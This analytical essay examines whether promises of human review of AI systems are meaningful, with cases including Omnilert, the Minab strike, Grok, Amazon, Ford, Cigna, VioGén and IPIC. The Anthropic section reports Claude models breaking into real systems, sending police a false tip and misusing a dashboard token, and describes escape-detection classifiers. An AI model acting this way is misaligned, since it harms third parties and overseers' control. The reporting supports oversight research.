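On 17 November 2026 Allen and three other current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. No court has tested their allegations. They allege that reviewers at Omnilert looked at the image, missed the error and forwarded the alert, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The district's timeline leaves out this review. If that is right, "rapid human verification" covers both Omnilert's review, which passed a bag of chips as a gun, and the district's review, which caught the mistake.

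The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot from the alert and that the officer forwarded it to the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a blog post that relays The Guardian's reporting. If true, this helps explain why the cancellation had no effect. Cancelling the alert would not have changed the screenshot, so the officers who received it would have seen an apparent gun and no sign that anyone had ruled one out.

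*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That accusation goes further than the inspector general's findings. The district had a procedure for false alerts, and its reviewers followed it within two minutes. The more specific allegation, that officials had no adequate way to communicate a cancellation, fits the findings better. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Omnilert has said it is reviewing the lawsuit and is "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced".

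The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. This would have addressed the failure at Kenwood more directly than retraining, because the dispatcher would have known about the cancellation whether or not the principal had noticed it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

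On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. In March, Turse (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more in *Pentagon Report*. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's investigation in September counted at least 123 children among the dead.

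Turse reported that the Pentagon had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and uses AI to help find and manage targets, and people soon asked whether AI had picked the school as a target. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, gave a general assurance that "humans will always make final decisions". Central Command repeated it in April.

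Cooper's sentence omits nearly all of the six particulars. It states that humans decide and have the last word, but it doesn't cover their competence, their time, what they can see or who answers for a mistake. "Decisions" is also a weaker commitment than "review", because an officer can decide to approve a strike without checking anything. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, at least calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In principle, "always" makes the assurance as easy to falsify as the bank's "every alert", but outsiders could hardly ever find out about a strike that no human had approved, because the records that would reveal it are secret.

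Bloomberg reported in June that the military had finished its investigation in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* notes that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. In early July the Associated Press still described the public account as incomplete (Frankel 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). Mabourakh's opinion piece *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) accused the administration of stonewalling. EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished on 23 October, and no final report seems to have appeared since.

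The fullest account of the findings therefore comes from Bloomberg's sources. They said that in 2019 an American intelligence analyst examined a site in Minab that the files listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and realised that it was an elementary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to prepare strikes, and the correction never reached the commanders. At least two databases where analysts could leave such remarks had the same problem.

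In Minab, as at Kenwood, a person had looked at the evidence and got the right answer, but the people who acted on the error never saw that answer. The principal missed a message that was a few minutes old, and the commanders lacked one from seven years before. A claim that humans make the final decision doesn't help with either failure, because both corrections came before that decision and from someone other than the people making it.

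Investigators also found that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed, according to officials whom Bloomberg cited in September. A further step for vetting targets was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for this site. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database notices that the intelligence on targets was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a motive to stress this, though the reporting is CNN's. If the report is accurate, the people with the final say went ahead despite a warning from the software.

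Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in selecting the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes, but a recommendation could mean several things. The software might have classified the building as military from images. It might have raised the site's priority on a list that people had already made. Or it might only have shown an officer the old database entry with the error in it. These possibilities would put very different amounts of blame on the AI.

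Some coverage has gone well beyond this evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, has a headline that its text doesn't support. The text, citing officials involved in an unreleased review, lists overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes. By contrast, David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said at a conference in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Petraeus is probably right, but he was stating a belief, and it leaves open what that human knew.

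### The arithmetic of a thousand targets in a day

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help. A single reviewer working through 1,000 targets in that time without sleeping would have had about 86 seconds for each, barely more than the bank's invented contractor had for a fraud alert.

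The figure is alarming, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. The military had more than one reviewer. If 20 teams had split the work, each could have spent nearly 29 minutes on every target it reviewed that day, and with 100 teams it would have been almost two and a half hours. The targets could also have been reviewed earlier, because armed forces keep lists of fixed targets such as bases and depots and study them long before a war. The Minab site had been in American files since at least 2019, so planners could have spent a week on it. On the other hand, reviewers also have to look at the targets they reject, so there must have been more cases than strikes, which would have left less time for each.

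O'Connor writes that the total had reached 13,000 after one month. That is an average of about 430 a day, or 3.3 minutes each for one reviewer working around the clock. The pace had dropped, but these later strikes may be a better test of human review than the first thousand, because a military can prepare its opening targets for years, while many of the targets it finds during a war need a decision within days or hours.

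To treat any of this as evidence about review, readers would need to know how many people vetted targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected. Central Command could give this information in general terms without identifying any target or officer, which would make Cooper's assurance much more meaningful.

### Whether speed or old records failed the school

There are two competing accounts of the human role in Minab. In the first, AI systems propose targets faster than people can examine them, so the officer's final approval becomes a formality. O'Connor cites former officials who say that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems for "generating as many potential high-value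 military targets for strikes as possible".

Semafor and Lawfare published the rival account, in which humans and their databases were at fault and the argument over AI is a distraction. People mislabeled the site, failed to connect the databases, left old images in use, and cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. None of this required AI, and an officer with paper maps could have bombed the same school for the same reason.

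The second account better explains where the error came from. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the mistake was in the files in 2019, and an analyst had already found it, but no one had corrected the official record. Blaming the AI would then understate the responsibility of the people in charge of those files.

It is less convincing about why nobody caught the error in 2026. Old records are a common problem in military intelligence, and catching them is one of the main reasons to have a person check a target. A recent satellite image might have been enough. The first account is about whether an officer could have obtained one and had time to look at it. If the unpublished review does contain the reported finding of overreliance on AI, the investigators themselves thought AI had some relevance.

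Both accounts could be true. Someone carelessly enters false information in the database, the software quickly passes it on with hundreds of other entries, and an officer approves it because everything on the screen agrees. But everything on the screen might come from the same old entry, in which case the agreement wouldn't show that the entry was correct. The detective in Fargo was in a similar position when comparing a suspect with a face that the software had supplied.

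Cooper's assurance is compatible with every version of these events, whether an officer studied the site for a week and misread a photograph or approved a list of 50 targets at a glance. But if humans always make the final decision, some human made this one, and Central Command ought to be able to say who, at least by rank and role. President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike before the investigation was finished, according to Erfan.

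### Other assurances about military AI

AI can also mislead a human decision-maker without proposing a target. CNN reported in September 2026 on a false report about a Chinese ship that someone had produced with AI assistance. An assurance that a human makes the final decision doesn't cover such a report, which affects what the decision-maker believes beforehand. An officer who has plenty of time may still decide wrongly because of it.

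There is no public testimony about how long the reviewers took for Minab, but there is some for Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call described in April 2024. Intelligence officers told them that early in the Gaza war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to one source, an officer would typically spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

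The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called its information systems tools for analysts, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The army thus disputed the description of Lavender, but its reply does less to rebut the officers' claim about the 20 seconds than it seems to. Like the editors of the Danish newspaper Politiken, the army answered a claim about practice mostly by describing procedure. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their account any more easily than the army's. Log files showing how long each case stayed open would help to settle the question.

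In November 2026, after President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention military decisions.

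"Involved" is a weaker word than any Cooper used. In a sense, the analyst who first labelled the Minab site was involved in the decision to strike it. And because there was no agreed text, either government could later say it had understood something else. Presidents Biden and Xi had at least put a narrower understanding in writing in November 2024, when the White House's summary of their meeting affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

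## Promises of more human review and what followed

A promise of closer review gives outsiders something to check later. An investigator can note its exact words and date, work out what would count as keeping it, and look for evidence that the organisation did so. If there is another similar failure, the investigator also has to ask whether the promised measure was already in place and would have applied. The Baltimore County school district's plan to train staff twice a year would be easy to check this way, but many promises are vaguer.

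### xAI's round-the-clock team

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, the instructions that shape its answers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change had bypassed its existing code review. xAI therefore already had a human check when it promised more. It said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review and would publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. According to Gizmodo, it also said it was "putting in place a 24/7 monitoring team" for bad answers that automated systems had missed, so that it could "respond faster if all other measures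 fail".

The monitoring promise covers only one of the six particulars, who reviews, and identifies them only as a "team". "24/7" means that somebody is always on duty, but doesn't specify how long they have for each answer. A week has 168 hours, so five employees working 40 hours each could keep one person at a desk around the clock. That would satisfy the wording however many answers Grok gave. xAI didn't say how the team would learn of problems that its software had missed, or whether the team could take Grok offline. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff behind the unauthorised change.

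Teslarati's *xAI tackles Grok's unsolicited responses after unauthorized change* reported that the team was "now in place". This presents an announcement as an accomplished fact, and it isn't independent evidence that xAI had hired or reassigned anyone. It remains unclear whether the team ever existed.

On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI later blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. In a letter that month, a congressional task force recalled the extra checks promised in May and asked what tests xAI ran before releasing updates (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

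Sixteen hours is a long time for a company that had promised to respond faster, but it doesn't prove that xAI had no monitoring team. The team might have spotted the posts at once but lacked the authority to withdraw the update. The worst posts might have come late in the 16 hours. Or nobody might have been on duty. Only this last explanation would mean xAI had broken its promise to have a team. To know which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know when the first bad post appeared, when staff saw it and when somebody acted.

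The promise to publish prompts was far easier to check. In July reporters could read on GitHub that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and see when the company removed the line. Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a clue to the cause of the failure without having to rely on xAI's word, though it didn't prevent the failure.

Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and many of these appeared publicly on X. Unlike the failure in May, this one came from users' requests and not from tampering with a prompt, so it would be a stretch to say it broke the promise about prompt changes. It is harder to reconcile with a working monitoring team, because X didn't announce a general block on editing real people into revealing clothing until mid-January, after the images had been in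 the news for days. A team on duty around the clock could hardly have missed them, so if it existed, it probably could not stop the feature or had to wait for executives to decide.

### Why a second failure proves little by itself

Suppose a company's software makes 50 serious errors a year, and the company keeps its promise by hiring reviewers who catch 80% of them. The public sees only the ten errors that still get through and may conclude that nothing has changed, although the reviewers stopped 40.

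A period without newsworthy failures is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. If a company has such a failure once every two years on average, and the failures occur independently, it has about a 61% chance of getting through any given year without one. A company that promised more reviewers and hired none would therefore probably have no newsworthy failure in the first year.

### Amazon's sign-off rule

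In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week. The longest lasted about six hours and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the problem. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

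Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* gives the rule the same scope, but the headline of TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* extends it to senior engineers. The narrower version is more likely because the Financial Times saw the note.

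Either way, the rule is much more specific than xAI's promise. It specifies the reviewer's rank, which is some indication of competence, and gives that person the authority to hold up a change. It doesn't specify how long a review should take, what the reviewer must look at, or who is responsible if an approved change breaks the site. The rule was also an instruction to employees that leaked. In public, Amazon called its review of the website's availability "part of normal business", so it promised customers very little.

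Amazon's account of the cause fits the rule badly. The company said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code was not to blame. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If the engineer read the advice and then wrote the change by hand, it is unclear whether it counts as AI-assisted. If the engineer was already senior, the narrower rule wouldn't apply. Even a careful reviewer could approve competent code based on bad advice. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to see the advice and know that the wiki page was out of date.

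Amazon does not appear to have published figures on how much work the rule created. In an invented example, a senior engineer reviews the work of eight juniors who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. At ten minutes per change, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. The workload grows as the tools improve, because juniors who write code faster submit more of it. The rule as reported allows a senior engineer under that pressure to slow everyone down or to approve changes after a glance.

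The sign-offs may not have been permanent. *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, describes them alongside a 90-day "code safety reset". If the sign-offs were part of the reset, they could have lapsed by the summer.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether similar failures have recurred, because Amazon's account of an outage may not mention AI. At least one had happened before, in December 2025, when Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage after its AI coding tool, Kiro, deleted and recreated a coding environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. But when the retail site went down in March, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", Fortune (2026) reports. The public learned of a wider pattern involving AI only because somebody leaked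 the note.

### Ford's investment in experienced reviewers

Amazon relied on senior engineers it already had, but Ford spent money on getting more. In June 2026, Ford executives admitted that they had expected too much of AI and automated quality checks. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told Bloomberg that the company had increasingly depended on automated checks and was "not getting the desired results", according to Brian Solis' *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*.

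Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" around 350 veteran engineers over three years, according to GoAuto. Many headlines said that it had rehired them all, but some had never left and others came from suppliers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that the veterans act as "internal auditors" who run mandatory weekly design reviews and look for likely points of failure before a design reaches the factory. They also train junior staff.

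Ford gave more detail about competence than xAI or Amazon did. It said its reviewers had decades of design experience, and explained how they use it and at what stage they see a design. The weekly schedule gives some indication of how much time they have, though an hour could be spent on one hose fitting or on 30 parts. Ford called the reviews mandatory, but that doesn't establish whether a veteran who finds a flaw can block the design or only record an objection. Ford also didn't say who is responsible for a flaw that the review misses.

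The company also made its claim after it had acted, so the claim is mostly about the past and could be checked against its payroll. If each engineer costs $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, 350 of them cost $52.5 million a year, much more than a company would need to spend just to sound careful.

The results are encouraging. Ford came first in J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). But Ford also kept its AI inspection systems, including one that uses smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line, and it credits the veteran engineers and the AI together. The ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

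The case against the old arrangement is equally uncertain. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures*, an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that attributes 94 recalls to the AI systems. But according to several of the notes on individual articles in the same entry, the systems caused no harm. Ford admitted only that it did not get the results it wanted. Recalls are also a slow measure, because a company may recall a car years after designing it. A recall in 2027 of a model designed in 2022 would provide no evidence about the work of reviewers who arrived in 2024.

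### Anthropic's decision to cut the connection

Anthropic responded to one set of failures by removing its AI systems' access to the internet during tests. At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. It was taking part in an automated test that involved making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

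Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding. The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

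During those 72 days, Anthropic announced tighter monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's response to incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspect ones. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Claude sent the police tip six weeks before Anthropic announced these measures, but a reader who learned of the tip in October could easily conclude that they had failed. News reports naturally lead with the date a failure was disclosed, but the date it happened matters more here.

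Anthropic's August post openly describes problems with human review. When automated monitors flagged a training environment (a set of practice tasks a model learns from) as faulty, a person had to judge the flag. By the spring of 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in its main training mix and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This promise is more useful than asking reviewers to be careful, because an auditor could check a dismissed flag against the criteria.

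More human review would not have been enough for the search that followed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and missed a batch that contained a fourth break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Spending one minute on each of those would take a person about 153,000 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work. At this scale, people can review only what software selects for them, so they depend on the software not to miss much.

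On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip and other cases, some of them on government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which Europa Press reported under the headline *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Access is to stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

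Outsiders can define such a restriction precisely, because a test machine either has internet access or doesn't. An auditor with access to the machine could check by trying to load a web page from inside. Someone who runs a website could disprove the claim from their own records if they could trace a form submitted after the cut-off to one of Anthropic's evaluations. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove a promise to pay more attention. The restriction also works when reviewers are tired or looking elsewhere. Without a connection, Haiku could still have written the false tip, but no police force would have received it.

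A restriction can fail without anyone noticing, so a statement that access is off is only an assurance until someone checks. In the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company now says that testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation.

The cut-off also applies only to evaluations. In one of the October cases, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. That was internal use, so the cut-off would not have prevented it. For such work, Anthropic says it is moving its agents to infrastructure with "strong containment", which is a less specific commitment than cutting the connection.

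The condition for restoring access is even vaguer, because Anthropic will judge for itself what counts as "reliably". It says its new tools blocked all the cases in the report when it tested them. That is a reasonable minimum, but the tools may still miss new kinds of cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it underlined the need for independent verification. A permanent ban would avoid the question of what counts as reliable, but Anthropic could then never test how the models behave on the live web, where customers use them.

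### Records that would settle the matter

To check whether an organisation kept its promise, people need to know when the measure took effect, which cases it covered and what the reviewers did with them. For xAI, duty rosters and a time-stamped log of incidents would be enough. Amazon would need to provide a list of AI-assisted changes showing who approved each one, how long they had it open and how often they sent changes back. Its investigators would also have to classify later outages by the same test they used in March, because otherwise a change of definition could look like an improvement.

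To find out whether a promise helped, outsiders need rates as well as counts. Ten failures among 1,000 changes and ten among 10,000 produce the same number of news stories, but the second rate is a tenth of the first. Ford could report defects by the year it designed each part, and compare designs that went through the weekly reviews with earlier ones. Planting errors for reviewers to find, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, would test the reviewers more directly.

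Companies have fair reasons not to publish such records in full, since logs can expose trade secrets, security flaws and the names of junior staff. An outside examiner could read them in confidence and publish the totals. Anthropic said in August that it planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the cybersecurity incidents. The same arrangement could cover a promise of human review if the examiner can see the original logs and doesn't need the company's permission to report that nobody was on duty.

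## How long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the system

Organisations seldom publish how long their reviewers spend on a case, but outsiders can often estimate it from three numbers:

> average time per case = (number of reviewers × working time of each) ÷ number of cases

If the working time includes hours that reviewers spend on other duties, the true average is lower than the result. The average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time among cases. A reviewer who approves 99 cases in one second each and studies the hundredth for 20 minutes averages about 13 seconds per case. This may be sensible if there is a good way to pick the hundredth case.

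### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Cigna's PxDx system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular diagnoses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system sends it to a company doctor to deny. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

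At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of physician time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A doctor who works 40 eight-hour days in two months has 320 hours, so Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors doing nothing else.

The 1.2-second figure depends on how Cigna measured the time, but the number of cases also implies very short reviews. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to an internal scorecard. Even if that doctor had spent all 320 working hours on PxDx, the average would have been less than ten seconds per claim. A former Cigna doctor described denying 50 claims in ten seconds.

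Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records, so more time would not have helped much. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He said a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had made more sense to pay cheap claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving.

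Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate. In a television interview carried by OPB, the presenter relayed Cigna's argument that automation leaves its doctors more time for complex reviews. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed that the system automatically approves claims that match the list. Cigna's description is therefore accurate for those claims, and saving doctors' time for difficult cases is a good reason to automate easy ones. But the 300,000 claims were denied, and Cigna offered no other figure for the time its doctors spent on them. The system was later the subject of a lawsuit.

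In ProPublica's main example, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although they probably would not have shown one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. No one would review the other 285,000 again, however many were mistaken.

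### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change or reject. It was about 99% for the Baltimore County staff who cancelled false gun alerts. For systems that assess people's risks or needs, reported rates are usually far lower.

Spanish police use VioGén, introduced in 2007, to estimate how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers accept the calculated risk level about 95% of the time, according to New York Times reporting that The Star reprinted in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) and *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

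That figure may be much older than the articles. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditing organisation Eticas, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both take the same 95% from a study published in 2014. The Times attributed its figure to officials, who may have been repeating the study or may have had newer data that gave the same result. Spain changed its police protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so a rate from 2014 is weak evidence of current practice.

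Eticas also gives the 95% figure two different meanings. It first writes that the score stays unaltered 95% of the time, and a page later that 95% of officers chose not to alter it. If every officer changed one score in 20, the first claim would be true and the second false.

Officers can also disagree with VioGén in ways that the override rate doesn't count. The current protocol, the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), allows them to raise the risk level but not to lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it, and the records will show agreement. The protocol also lets officers redo the initial questionnaire as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. This lets them add what they learn about the case in that time, but an officer who doubts the result can also change an answer,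 get a different level and accept that one, and the records would show no override.

The ministry reports more than 7.1 million assessments and 31,352 police users since July 2007, or roughly 13 assessments per user per year. Specialist officers presumably do many more, and all the officers have other work. Still, the average user is under far less pressure than Cigna's doctors were, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the whole 95%. It may explain some of it, since Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the system less when their workload rises.

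The Times also reported that about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. Of 98 killings that a judicial review examined, 55 were of women with one of these two ratings. These grim numbers don't show that officers should have overridden the software, because some women with a correctly low rating will still be attacked. In November 2024 about 85% of active cases had low ratings. If the share was similar when the killings took place, the low-rated group accounted for 85% of the cases but 56% of the deaths, so the ratings did carry some information. To judge the reviewers, an investigator would have to find out from the 55 files how often the officer knew something alarming that the questionnaire did not cover.

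Spain introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (2025). It rates a woman's risk on four levels, from low to extreme, and no longer has a "no risk" rating. Its override rate does not seem to be public yet. The ministry has seldom let academics use VioGén's data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

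Poland's job centres had a similar arrangement from 2014 to 2019. Staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Some questions sounded open, but staff had to choose from a fixed list of answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22, according to HIIG, a German research institute. HIIG reports that 2% of people ended up in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Staff could change the result but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in 100, a figure that is at least seven years old.

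*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish staff's work published in July 2025, argues that earlier research concentrated on mental limitations, such as trusting the computer too much, and neglected the setting. It identifies four types of factors that shape how staff oversee a system, including policy and the organisation they work in. People who claimed benefits could do little to expose errors themselves. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended letting them appeal against their profile. Without appeals, officials had little chance of learning how many profiles were wrong.

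### When disagreeing takes more work

The British Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration case to deal with next and what action to consider. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The software reportedly requires officials to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

In an invented example, an official gets 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about 12 of them. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but rejecting one requires a written explanation that takes three minutes, so rejecting all 12 takes 36 minutes. An official who is behind schedule can save that time by accepting them instead. An auditor who later checks the files will also find reasons only for the rejections.

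The Home Office has a reasonable case on the other side, set out in *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the British data protection and freedom-of-information regulator. The Home Office told the ICO that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger anything by itself. An official must still enter the action in another system, so acceptance takes more effort than a single click. Asking staff for reasons when they reject a recommendation also helps developers correct the rules. The Home Office could keep this benefit and remove most of the imbalance by also asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances.

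There seems to be no published figure for how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations. The Home Office said it takes a random sample every year to check its data and rules, but this does not necessarily check the people applying the rules. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International asked the ICO to investigate IPIC and a second immigration tool over their use of migrants' data (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025).

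### Two offices with the same override rate

Even a current and complete override rate can't distinguish passive reviewers from an accurate system. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn | 45 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers overturn | 5 | 10 |
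| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 170 |

Both offices can truthfully say that a human reviewed every case and that reviewers overruled the software 5% of the time. But office A's reviewers catch 90% of the errors and office B's catch 20%. The override log doesn't show which recommendations were wrong, so nobody can use it alone to calculate the share of errors caught.

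Sometimes later events reveal an error, as when an outside doctor reverses an insurer's denial. These known errors are useful, but they are mostly of one kind. Patients appeal denials but hardly ever payments, so an insurer that relied on appeals would learn almost nothing about claims it paid by mistake. In Spain, a further attack can show that a woman needed more protection than she got, but no event shows as clearly that she needed less.

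Planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci propose, avoids the wait. If a manager slips 40 wrong recommendations into each office's normal work, the reviewers in office A should catch about 36 of them and those in office B about eight. Forty cases are enough to tell these two offices apart but too few to distinguish a 20% catch rate from a 30% one. The planted cases have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them, and someone has to make sure a missed one doesn't lead to a real denial or arrest. The test also needs repeating, because a reviewer who is alert in the first week may not be in the sixth month. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends checking whether users can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it.

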